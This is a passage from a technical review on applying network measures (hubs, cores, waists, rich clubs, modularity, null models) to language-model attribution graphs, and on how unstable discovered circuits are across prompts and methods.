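Both components of an error node cause problems for network analysis. Missing features are real nodes that the graph has merged into one. The transcoder's mistakes create edges that only correct other edges. If features contribute 1.2 to a target where the true contribution is 1.0, the error node supplies −0.2. Taking absolute values then gives the target an incoming strength of 1.4 instead of 1.0.

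### Why a well-connected error node is not a hub

An error node can have many outgoing edges because it combines many unrelated things. Suppose a transcoder lacks 20 features that are active at one layer and token, and each would have had edges to 5 later features, with no overlap. The error node that replaces them has 100 outgoing edges. It may then rank first by out-degree, even though none of the missing features would have been a hub.

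A better transcoder could shrink the same error or split it into separate features without any change to the model, so an error node with many edges is evidence about the transcoder. An analyst can still use the node to decide where to look, because the missing features could include a real hub. But the graph alone can't distinguish a hidden hub from, for example, 20 ordinary features combined in one node.

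### Four ways to handle them

An analyst can keep error nodes as ordinary nodes, delete them, delete them and rescale the remaining inputs, or leave them out of the measures but report their share of influence. The table applies each treatment to the six-node example. Path lengths are averages weighted by path strength.

| Treatment | Degree of b and c | Average path length | Ranking by influence |
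|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 and 3 | 2.60 | c 0.70, e 0.66, b 0.48, a 0.42, r 0.34 |
| Delete | 3 and 3 | 2.85 | c 0.70, e 0.66, b 0.48, a 0.42 |
| Delete and rescale | 3 and 3 | 2.78 | e 1.00, c 0.78, b 0.53, a 0.47 |
| Report the share | 3 and 3 | 2.85 | As for "Delete", plus 34% from errors |

**Keeping error nodes** raises the degree of every feature they connect to. Here it makes b the top hub by degree, but only because of its edge from r. It also makes paths look shorter, because errors enter partway through the computation. In the malware example, an analyst might conclude that the model reaches a refusal in very few steps, when the earlier steps are missing from the graph.

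**Deleting error nodes** removes these effects and leaves each feature's influence unchanged, since no path runs through an error node. But the graph no longer shows that half of b's input is unexplained. Features that got nearly all their input from errors may have no path from the prompt.

**Rescaling** makes the remaining inputs of each node sum to 1 again. This assumes that the missing input came from the known sources in the same proportions. It raises the token's influence from 0.66 to 1, so the replacement score becomes perfect by construction. The features keep their order in this example, but rescaling can change the order in other graphs. Suppose a feature with an influence of 0.5 gets 90% of its input from errors and 10% from another feature, g. Then g has an influence of 0.05 through this feature. Rescaling raises that to at least 0.5, so g might become a leading hub because of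 one weak edge. The standard pruning algorithm has the same effect whenever its node cut drops an error node.

**Reporting the error share** is the safest default. The analyst computes degree and path length without the error nodes, measures influence on the full graph, and reports the replacement score with the results. Tracing each leading feature's input to its sources also helps. In the example, errors account for none of a's input, 20% of c's and 50% of b's, so a claim that b is a hub needs more caution than the same claim about c.

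None of the four treatments can restore the missing edges into error nodes, and those edges could change the ranking. Suppose feature a is the sole cause of the error r. It should then get credit for r's influence as well as its own, which would raise its score to 0.42 + 0.34 = 0.76 and put it ahead of c. The missing edges should affect early features most, because more of their effects can pass through later errors. Hub rankings may therefore favour late layers even before pruning.

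An analyst can test for this by changing a candidate feature in the original model and measuring how much the later errors change. If they change a lot, the feature probably has more influence than the graph shows.

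## Which hubs and cores can be measured?

Attribution graphs and component graphs have no directed cycles, so some standard network measures fail on them and others change meaning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines attribution graphs as weighted, acyclic directed graphs. Analysts can still rank hubs, but they can find a densely connected core only by ignoring edge direction. Rich-club, small-world and modularity scores also need a null model that preserves the order of the layers.

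### Why a directed core is always empty

If node X can reach node Y along the arrows, then Y can't reach X, because the two routes together would form a cycle and the graph has none. So no two nodes can affect each other, which rules out any core whose members exchange information in both directions.

A much weaker definition fails too. Suppose a core only has to be a set of nodes in which every member receives an edge from another member. Such a set is always empty:

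1. Start at any member and step back along an edge to the member that sends it.
2. Keep stepping back. Every member has a sender inside the set, so there is always a next step.
3. The set is finite, so the walk eventually returns to a member it has already visited.
4. The arrows between the two visits form a directed cycle, which contradicts the assumption that the graph has none.

*Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, 2010) defines inputs and outputs using a version of this fact, that an acyclic graph always has at least one node without incoming edges and one without outgoing edges. The same walk in the forward direction rules out a core whose members all send edges to one another.

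In the eight-node drawing from the first section, A, B, C and D form a 3-core if we ignore edge directions. If we instead require every member to receive an edge from another member, we have to remove A because it receives none. B's only input came from A, so we remove B next, followed by C and D.

A k-core of one of these graphs therefore always ignores edge directions, and a study should state this. *A Path Already Walked* warns against replacing directed measures with undirected ones without saying so. An undirected core also doesn't show that its nodes affect each other. A, B, C and D share many edges, but D can never affect A, although A can affect D. Information can return from a language model's late layers to its early ones only through the tokens the model writes, and a graph of one output token doesn't include that loop.

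### Degree depends on layer and token

Since edges run only to later layers and never to earlier tokens, a feature's position limits its degree. With L layers and T tokens, a feature in layer ℓ at token p can

- send to (L − ℓ) × (T − p + 1) places, and
- receive from (ℓ − 1) × p places,

where a place is one layer at one token. The table applies this to 17 layers and a ten-token prompt, leaving out token, error and output nodes.

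| Position of the feature | Can send to | Can receive from | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first token | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Layer 1, last token | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Layer 9, fifth token | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| Layer 17, first token | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Layer 17, last token | 0 | 160 | 160 |

A feature's position alone can change its number of possible neighbours tenfold. Before pruning, nearly every possible edge has some weight, so ranking features by degree would mostly sort them by position.

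Some of this happens in any ordered network. *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) describes a model in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. If the edges are reversed to point from earlier nodes to later ones, expected out-degree falls linearly from twice the average at the first node to zero at the last, while expected in-degree rises from zero to twice the average. These trends cancel in the model, so expected total degree is the same at every node, but they don't cancel in an attribution graph because its edges must follow both layer and token order. An analyst can correct for this by dividing each feature's degree by the number of edges it could have had, or by comparing each feature only with others in the same position.

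Incoming strength can't identify hubs once the inputs to each node sum to 1, because every node that has inputs then has the same incoming strength. If the analyst prunes the graph but keeps the original weights, incoming strength varies again, but it only measures the share of each node's input that remains after pruning. Outgoing strength is still informative.

### Ranking the hubs

The six-node example from the pruning section shows how much the choice of hub measure matters. Its nodes are a token e, an error node r, features a, b and c, and an output y. The calculations below include r and y, but the table omits them.

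| Node | Out-degree | Betweenness | Path centrality | Influence | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| b | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Out-degree counts the later nodes that use a feature directly. A feature with a high out-degree broadcasts its information widely, so this measure comes closest to the workspace idea from the first section. It also depends more directly on the pruning threshold than the other measures here do.

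Betweenness identifies bottlenecks only on the shortest routes. Sabrin and Dovrolis (2016) object in *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks* that it undervalues a node that lies on many longer paths. This objection is especially strong for a transformer, because all routes carry information at once, not just the shortest. Weighted betweenness also requires a rule for turning strengths into distances. If the distance is −log(share of input), the shortest route is the one with the greatest strength. In the example, c then has the highest betweenness, 4, while a and b have 2 each. Without weights, b has the highest.

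Sabrin and Dovrolis instead propose path centrality, the number of routes from any source to any output that pass through a node. It equals the number of routes into the node multiplied by the number of routes out of it. Node b has two routes in and two out, so it lies on 2 × 2 = 4 of the six routes. But path centrality counts a very weak route as much as a strong one.

Influence is the weighted version of path centrality. Since each node's inputs sum to 1, the strengths of the paths that reach a node from tokens and error nodes also sum to 1. A node's influence is therefore the total strength of the complete paths that cross it. Three such paths cross feature c, with strengths of 0.42, 0.14 and 0.14, so 70% of the influence on the output passes through c. This makes influence the best of these measures for finding bottlenecks, but it doesn't measure broadcasting, since c ranks first with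 only one outgoing edge.

Influence closely resembles Katz centrality, which Sabrin and Dovrolis also criticise for penalising long paths and for treating sources like intermediate nodes. Scaling the inputs removes the first problem, but influence still treats sources like intermediate nodes, as the token's second place in the example shows. Analysts should therefore rank features separately from tokens.

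PageRank follows a walker who usually takes a random outgoing edge but sometimes, typically 15% of the time, jumps to a random node. In an acyclic graph the edges lead the walker towards the output, so the output gets the highest score (0.37 in the example) and late features come next. An analyst can reverse the walk, choose each step by share of input, and send every jump back to the output. The result is influence with an extra discount of 15% per step. The discount doesn't change the order of the nodes in the example, but e falls from 94% of c's score to 70%. Reversed PageRank mainly adds a bias towards nodes near the output.

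Sabrin and Dovrolis call PageRank and eigenvector centrality inappropriate for acyclic graphs but don't explain why. If we number an acyclic graph's nodes so that every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one, all nonzero entries of its adjacency matrix lie on one side of the diagonal. Every eigenvalue is then zero, so eigenvector centrality has no useful solution.

Out-degree and influence are the most useful pair to report because they measure different properties of a feature. A feature that scores high on both is a better candidate for a workspace-like hub than a feature that scores high on only one.

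### A waist instead of a core

Sabrin and Dovrolis use a directed alternative to the k-core, the smallest set of nodes that together lie on nearly all source-to-output paths (say 80–90%). They call this set a core, but its members need not be connected to one another, so their other term, the waist of an hourglass, is clearer.

Several of the top-ranked nodes may lie on the same paths, so together they don't necessarily form the waist. Sabrin and Dovrolis therefore pick the node with the highest path centrality, remove it, recalculate, and repeat until the chosen nodes cover enough paths. These nodes are guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many paths as the best possible set of the same size.

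The procedure also works with path strengths instead of counts. Among the features in the six-node example, c comes first, with an influence of 0.70. Once c is removed, a has no route to the output, so it adds nothing despite its influence of 0.42. Feature b adds 0.20, so the waist of b and c covers 90% of the total influence. This seems a better test than the k-core of whether a model routes information through a few parts, because it follows the arrows and measures the routing itself.

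It is harder to decide whether a waist is unusually narrow. *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018) compares it with the waist of a flat graph, in which sources connect directly to outputs:

H = 1 − (size of the waist) / (size of the flat graph's waist).

A score near 1 indicates a strong hourglass shape. But many attribution graphs have a single output node, which lies on every path. Both waists then consist of that one node, and H is 0 regardless of the rest of the graph. Excluding output nodes solves this, but the flat graph's waist then consists of tokens and error nodes. Longer prompts have more of both, so H will tend to rise with prompt length.

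### Rich clubs and small worlds

The normalised rich-club coefficient is

Φnorm(k) = Φ(k) / Φrand(k),

where Φ(k) is the density of edges among nodes with degree above k, and Φrand(k) is its average in the null model. Nodes with many edges will share some of them by chance, so Φ(k) means little alone.

In the eight-node drawing, the six nodes with at least three edges share 9 of 15 possible edges. The other two nodes, G and H, have two edges each. In any graph with the same degrees, the six nodes share 9 edges if G and H are connected and 8 if they aren't, so Φnorm can't exceed 9/8, or about 1.13. If the random graphs also keep the node order and each node's in- and out-degree, G's one outgoing edge must go to H, the only node after it. Φnorm is then exactly 1, so the six nodes don't form a rich club despite sharing most of their possible edges.

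The small-world coefficient combines two such ratios:

σ = (C / Crand) / (L / Lrand).

C is clustering, the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are connected to each other, averaged over all nodes. L is the average shortest path length. Both depend heavily on density, because dense graphs have high clustering and short paths. In an unpruned graph with nearly every possible edge, C and L barely differ from their values in a comparable random graph, so σ is close to 1.

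Path length is also a problem because at least half of all ordered pairs of nodes in an acyclic graph have no directed path between them. Ignoring edge directions gives most of these pairs a path, but often a meaningless one. For example, two tokens that feed the same feature would be two steps apart, although neither can affect the other through that feature. Global efficiency is an alternative that averages one divided by the distance across all pairs, counting unreachable pairs as zero. *A Path Already Walked* cautions that dense attention can make some efficiency statistics trivial.

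### Modularity in an ordered graph

Modularity has a null model built into its formula:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aij − γ ki kj / 2m) δ(ci, cj).

Here Aij is 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 otherwise, k is degree, and m is the number of edges. The last factor is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The parameter γ, usually 1, controls how finely the formula divides the graph. The term ki kj / 2m is the number of edges expected between the two nodes by chance, and it is counted even for pairs that can't be connected, such as two features in the same layer.

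Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, point out that modularity could be high merely because an acyclic graph is unusual among graphs in general. Their version replaces the chance term with

expected edges from j to i = kin(i) × Π(λ/μ) × kout(j) / μ(j).

For each layer, μ is the number of edges that leave it or pass over it, and λ is the number that only pass over it. The product over the layers between j and i is the probability that an edge arriving at i didn't start in any of them.

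This correction lowers the modularity of the groups A–E and F–H from the 0.33 given in the first section to 0. Once we fix the order and the in- and out-degrees, every possible graph has exactly one edge from the first group to the second, so the observed number of edges inside the groups equals the expected number. The corrected modularity is also 0 whenever an analyst divides a graph into an early part and a late part. Groups can score above chance if they run side by side through the layers, as the routes for the last digit and the approximate size do in Haiku's addition graph.

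In most of the real networks that Speidel and colleagues tested, the correction made little difference. One grouping of about 30,000 physics papers in a citation network had a modularity score of 0.733 with the undirected formula and 0.729 with the acyclic one. The difference was probably small because research topics also develop in parallel over time. The groups were less stable. In a second citation network, four methods were compared two at a time, and each two agreed on only 28–34% of the pairs of papers that either method had grouped together. The modularity score may therefore be more trustworthy than the membership of any particular group.

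### Building the random graphs

Karrer and Newman build a random acyclic graph by first giving each node its observed numbers of incoming and outgoing edge ends. In the direction used here, their algorithm then goes through the nodes from first to last and joins each incoming end to a random unused outgoing end of an earlier node. It may connect the same two nodes twice, which matters little in large sparse graphs.

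One of four methods that Goñi and colleagues describe starts from the real graph instead:

1. Pick two edges at random, u → v and w → x.
2. Replace them with u → x and w → v.
3. Undo the swap if it duplicates an existing edge or creates one that runs backwards.
4. Repeat many times. They used about 262,000 attempts for each random graph.

Every node keeps its in-degree and out-degree. For an attribution graph, the third step has to check token order as well as layer order. If each weight stays with the node that receives it, that node's input weights will still sum to 1. Swapping only edges that connect the same two layers also preserves the number of edges between each pair of layers. *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences* reports that the two common algorithms, swapping edges and joining edge ends, can both produce some graphs more often than others.

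The right null model depends on the claim. Testing whether a node is a hub by degree requires random graphs that keep the layer and token order and the number of edges between layers, but let individual degrees vary. If they also preserved every node's degree, the node would have the same degree in all of them, so there would be nothing to compare. Claims about rich clubs and modules do require a null model that preserves degrees as well as these other properties.

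Results can depend almost entirely on the choice of null model. Goñi and colleagues measured how predictably in-degree and out-degree pair up across the edges of a worm's cell-lineage tree. The result was 206 standard deviations from a null model that preserved only total degree, but 1.3 from one that preserved in-degree and out-degree separately.

A null model can also be too strict. Only one graph without duplicate edges has the order and the in- and out-degrees of the eight-node drawing, so randomisation cannot change it and every measure will equal its random value. Goñi and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a dense citation network. Swaps that preserved only total degree changed about 87% of the edges, while swaps that preserved in- and out-degree changed at most about three-quarters. Pruned attribution graphs can have a density of around a third, so a study should report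 how many edges its swaps changed.

Still, a network can have structure that a strict null model doesn't explain. Karrer and Newman found that a model based on order and degree predicted much of the pattern of citations among US Supreme Court decisions. But highly cited decisions cited one another more than the model predicted, with a correlation of 0.184 in the data and 0.022 in the model.

### The tests proposed in 2026

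*A Path Already Walked* proposes eight tests for transformers but reports no results from any of them. Besides the declarations listed in the first section, it recommends that researchers state how they treat disconnected nodes and which behaviour the graph should predict. It also recommends that any null model preserve the relevant architecture, density, degrees and layer order. Such a null model suits tests for rich clubs, but requiring it for every test would make it impossible to test for hubs by degree, because each node would have the same degree in the null model as in the real graph.

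Two of the proposed tests bear directly on hubs and cores:

| Test | Claim | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Rich-club ordering | High-degree heads, neurons or features connect to one another more than in degree-preserving random graphs, and overlap with the important ones more than chance predicts | Φnorm is 1 or less, or the overlap is no better than random on held-out data |
| Small-world scaling | Graphs are more small-world than random graphs with the same architecture, and summaries of hubs improve predictions where individual units become less informative | σ is no higher than in the random graphs, and hub summaries predict no better than individual units |

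The rich-club test is the better of the two because failure of either part is enough to reject the claim. The small-world claim is rejected only if both of its parts fail, so it could stand even if σ were no different from chance. Pruning an attribution graph selects nodes by influence, so if influence also defines the "important" features in the rich-club test, some overlap with the hubs is almost guaranteed. An independent measure of importance, such as the effect of removing each feature from the original model, avoids this.

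The paper suggests starting with attention heads as nodes and held-out patching effects as edges. Researchers would fix the graph's density before computing any measure, then compare the result with random graphs that preserve layer order and the density between each pair of layers. The claim fails if the measure has similar values in the random graphs, or if it predicts patching results no better than a count of components does.

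The paper also acknowledges limits to borrowing from neuroscience. Because the analyst's choices can change the answer, it recommends using different data to discover a pattern and to confirm it. It also notes that controllability measures, which are meant to identify the nodes from which one could steer a network, are already disputed for brains.

Some measures lose part of their meaning in a transformer even when calculated correctly. Neuroscientists often explain small-world structure as a compromise between keeping paths short and limiting the cost of long nerve fibres. A transformer has no comparable cost, because the residual stream connects distant layers directly. The paper still proposes an exploratory test of cost-efficiency, with depth of computation as one possible cost. It counts the test as failed if other reasonable definitions of cost remove the effect.

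## How much do the graphs vary between prompts?

The edges of a causal graph can change a lot between sets of prompts, even for the same task. In tests on three small models, two circuits found from resampled prompts shared, on average, only 56% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. Some of this variation comes from the model, which can use different parts for different kinds of sentence, and some comes from the discovery methods. Hubs may well be more stable than edges, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on language models.

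### An edge's score is an estimate

Circuit-discovery methods usually report one score per edge, although an edge has a separate effect on every prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat circuit discovery as a problem of estimating an average. Let S(e, x) be the effect of corrupting edge e on prompt x. The target is

μ(e) = the mean of S(e, x) over all prompts that pose the task.

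Nobody can run all of those prompts, so researchers average over a sample of n prompts and then apply a threshold or a top-k rule. The typical error of the sample mean is

standard error = σ(e) / √n,

where σ(e) is the standard deviation of the edge's effect across prompts.

Small errors in an edge's estimated effect can change the graph by moving the edge across the threshold. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.050, and the threshold is 0.095. With 100 prompts the standard error is 0.005, so the estimated effect falls below the threshold in about 16% of samples. If the standard deviation were 0.100, this would happen in about 31% of samples. An edge with a mean effect of 0.2 would almost never drop out with either standard deviation. Circuits are therefore least stable when many edges have effects close to the threshold.

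The bootstrap is a standard way to measure this instability without collecting new data. A researcher draws n prompts at random from the original n, with replacement, so that some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then finds a circuit from the new sample, repeats the procedure many times, and compares the circuits.

### The Jaccard overlap

Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index J, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either graph. Parekh used the same measure for pruning settings. Suppose one circuit contains A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D, and another contains A→B, B→C and B→D. They share two of the five distinct edges, so J = 2/5 = 0.4.

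Two 100-edge circuits that share half their edges score only 0.33 (50/150) on the index. A difference in size also lowers the score, as with Parekh's nested graphs. A 10-edge circuit and a 100-edge circuit can't score above 0.10.

### Resampling, rewording and changing the method

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the IOI, year and subject–verb agreement tasks. For each task, they compared circuits from 100 bootstrap samples, from new datasets of the same kind, and (for two of the tasks) from reworded prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits.

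| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not run |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not run |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not run |

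The column averages are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80. The perfect score for GPT-2 small means little, because its circuit had only one edge. Without that circuit, the bootstrap average drops to 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum bootstrap overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and only the one-edge circuit reaches it.

Bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new datasets did, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts. But the circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs and on only 15% with new datasets. The runs probably differed in something besides the choice of prompts, such as dataset or circuit size, so the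 columns are not directly comparable.

Changing the method had a larger effect on two of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of EAP and EAP-IG on the same data for Llama Instruct. The variants differed in where they took gradients, how they combined scores across prompts, and what they put in place of a corrupted activation. Each variant's circuit was compared with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. On the year task, one variant found 10 edges where the median circuit had 28, and they shared three (J = 0.086). On IOI, circuits of nine and six edges shared one (J = 0.071). On subject–verb agreement, the lowest overlap was 0.53.

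Both year-task circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so a researcher could not have chosen between them by accuracy. The two IOI circuits disagreed with it on about 69%, so it is doubtful that either describes how the model does the task.

The circuits also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 small's token vectors and found different circuits at different noise levels. Changing the noise level somewhat changes what the experiment measures, so the circuits would still differ between noise levels even with unlimited prompts.

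### Variation in the model and error in the estimate

To separate approximation error from variation in the model's behaviour, Méloux and colleagues measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, for IOI and the year task. An exact effect has no approximation error once the prompt and its corrupted version are fixed, so any variation across prompts comes from the model's behaviour on them. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean, and when the effects were estimated with EAP, it often exceeded the mean.

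Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP adds considerable noise, but EAP's scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects. Their relative variation was higher because the mean shrank proportionally more than the standard deviation. The higher relative variation still matters for a top-k rule, which depends only on how the edges rank.

More prompts would reduce the sampling error from both sources but wouldn't remove a consistent error in EAP. If EAP overrates an edge on every prompt, the edge will appear in every bootstrap circuit and look stable. High overlap therefore shows that a result is repeatable, but not that it is correct.

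Better estimates can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduce conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which takes about as much compute as EAP-IG. Where EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in the sender's output, CEAP weights the gradient at each step between the two inputs by the change that happens in that step:

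score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in the sender's output during step k).

An example from the paper shows why this can change the ranking. One activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its true contribution to the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.67 by the average gradient of 0.67 and gets 1.11. A second activation contributes 1.00, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the less important activation first. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which doesn't affect their order.)

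Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always gets this order right when the output is a sum of separate branches. A transformer's components also feed into one another, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for a whole model.

The paper tests CEAP on four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using four subsets of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsets at least as much as EAP-IG's. The paper plots this overlap over a range of circuit sizes but gives no average gain, so it's hard to say how much of the instability CEAP removes. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

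### Different sentence templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues also found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from many sentence templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". The circuits fell into two groups according to their templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The paper reports that circuits also depended on the template in IOI and the year task, and in Pythia-160M.

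Circuits for two prompts from the same task can share few edges. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754. They shared about 164 (Jaccard similarity 0.126). On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. When the first prompt's circuit replaced the full model on that prompt, the wrong form was 22 points more probable than the correct one.

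An average score can hide differences between templates. Suppose half the prompts use each of two templates, and an edge has an effect of 0.2 with one template and 0 with the other. Its mean is 0.1, which describes neither template, and its standard deviation is also 0.1, which looks like heavy noise. A bootstrap sample with more prompts from one template will give more weight to that template's edges. Some of the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in exact effects may therefore be a systematic difference between kinds of sentence. Building a separate graph for each template would show how much of the variation this explains.

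Wu and colleagues tested whether sparse models, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero, would use the same circuit for all templates. On a task of closing a quotation in Python code, the overlap between the circuits for different templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model of similar quality. Making the sparse models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but raised the overlap between different tasks by a similar amount. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

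### Different edges can do the same work

A low overlap doesn't prove that the model computes the answer in different ways, because a discovery method may keep either of two redundant routes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by running ACDC on five Pythia models, changing the words in a task while keeping its structure fixed. Each model saw five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and the first five again, and then had to produce the sixth. There were four groups of words, from rare to common, and a mixed group. Three repeats for each model and group gave 75 circuits.

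Circuits from the same word group overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different groups. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.385 within groups and 0.366 between groups. Nearly all the variation therefore appeared between repeats that used the same kind of words.

To test whether edges found for only one group also worked for other groups, the researchers added them to the edges common to all five groups and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other groups was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own group, so edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges found for at least three of the five groups alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

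This test can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers in which a single token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model copied an answer from the text or recalled it from memory. In six of these models, removing attention heads or MLP layers confirmed that the model used different parts for the two rules. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeats of the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

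*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found broad transfer on subject–verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found almost disjoint circuits. The two results are compatible because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the nouns within a fixed sentence structure, while Wu and colleagues changed the structure. A model may well use one mechanism for both "The keys near the cabinet" and "The spoons near the teapot", and another for a sentence with a relative clause. Wu and colleagues describe only one failure to transfer between templates in detail, so it is unclear how often this happens.

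Mahale (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which studies indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The study tested 15,840 combinations of the choices an analyst has to make, including the scoring method, metric, corruption and size threshold. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 0.04.

Much of that figure is due to differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and in about 47% of pairs one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other, which limits their overlap to at most 0.04.

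Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour takes place and how many components it involves. Between circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. The discovered circuits' greater consistency comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch nearly every component, so they always produce the same statement.

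The evidence that these circuits work differently is less clear. Two circuits were both right or both wrong in 60% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. But when accuracy is high, kappa can be near zero even if agreement is high. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, with unrelated errors, agree on about 90% of prompts and have a kappa of zero. The most accurate circuits in the study were close to this case, with 92% agreement. They fail on different prompts, but they could still share a mechanism on the prompts they get right. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits from the four larger models agreed in 78–93% of cases.

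The prompts mattered little in Mahale's study. The statement differed in 73% of pairs overall. Fixing the metric reduced this by 14 percentage points, fixing the wording of the prompts by less than 1 point, and fixing the sample of prompts by about 0.1. But the study used only two wordings, so the result doesn't contradict the template effect.

### Unstable edges and stable hubs

None of these four studies tests whether the same nodes remain hubs, and edge overlap can't show whether they do. A head could have ten edges on one prompt and ten edges to entirely different neighbours on another, in which case its edge overlap would be zero but its degree would be unchanged. Hubs can also change when overlap is high. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 95 have an overlap of 0.90, but if all five edges missing from the second circuit belonged to a node with eight edges, that node would no longer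 be a hub.

A list of edge frequencies from Méloux and colleagues provides some evidence of how much circuits vary. They collected 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small while varying the resampling and the method together. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, and only four appeared in more than 80% of circuits. Nine of the 50 most frequent edges involve the same MLP layer, the eleventh of twelve. Six of those nine appeared in only 50–59% of circuits, but the average circuit contained 5.8 of the nine, so the layer kept many connections while individual edges varied between circuits. The average doesn't show whether the layer's degree was steady, because the nine edges might all appear in large circuits and all be missing from small ones.

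There is better evidence that the same nodes recur, though how stable they look depends heavily on their size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, took the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts, using six tasks and five models. They measured how much of each prompt's circuit consisted of components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% for heads and MLP layers but only 3.9% for individual neurons.

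Stable nodes may reveal little about the task. A hub that appears on every prompt, for example, may be a layer the model needs for any text. Li and Subramani found that the component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task by about as much as removing the task's own circuit. In one of the Gemma models, 98.5% of the nodes in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers.

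The nodes in an attribution graph change with the prompt, but some recur. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared five differently worded prompts for each of 97 entities and found that their features overlapped more than expected by chance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models encode concepts such as toxicity. Across the graphs of 100 prompts, the features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A random feature is a weak baseline, because most features are inactive on any given prompt.

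Small changes in wording can also shift influence between nodes. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant, polite or insulting word to a question. The nodes most sensitive to the change gained influence, and what they call "core reasoning nodes" lost some. They sorted nodes by how much each node's activation varied, not by its connections, so the "core reasoning nodes" are not a core in the network sense.

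No published study appears to have tested whether hub rankings in a language model's causal graphs stay consistent across prompts. The closest study is *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which examined models that process both images and text. It ranked the neurons in each layer by their connections and checked how often the top 1% recurred across inputs. These hubs recurred more often than the neurons with the strongest activations, especially in the middle layers.

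Component graphs would be fairly simple to test directly, since their nodes are fixed. An analyst could compute a graph for each bootstrap sample, rank the nodes by a stated measure, and report how often each node is in the top 5%. Doing this separately for each template would show whether a node is a hub across the whole task or only for one kind of sentence.

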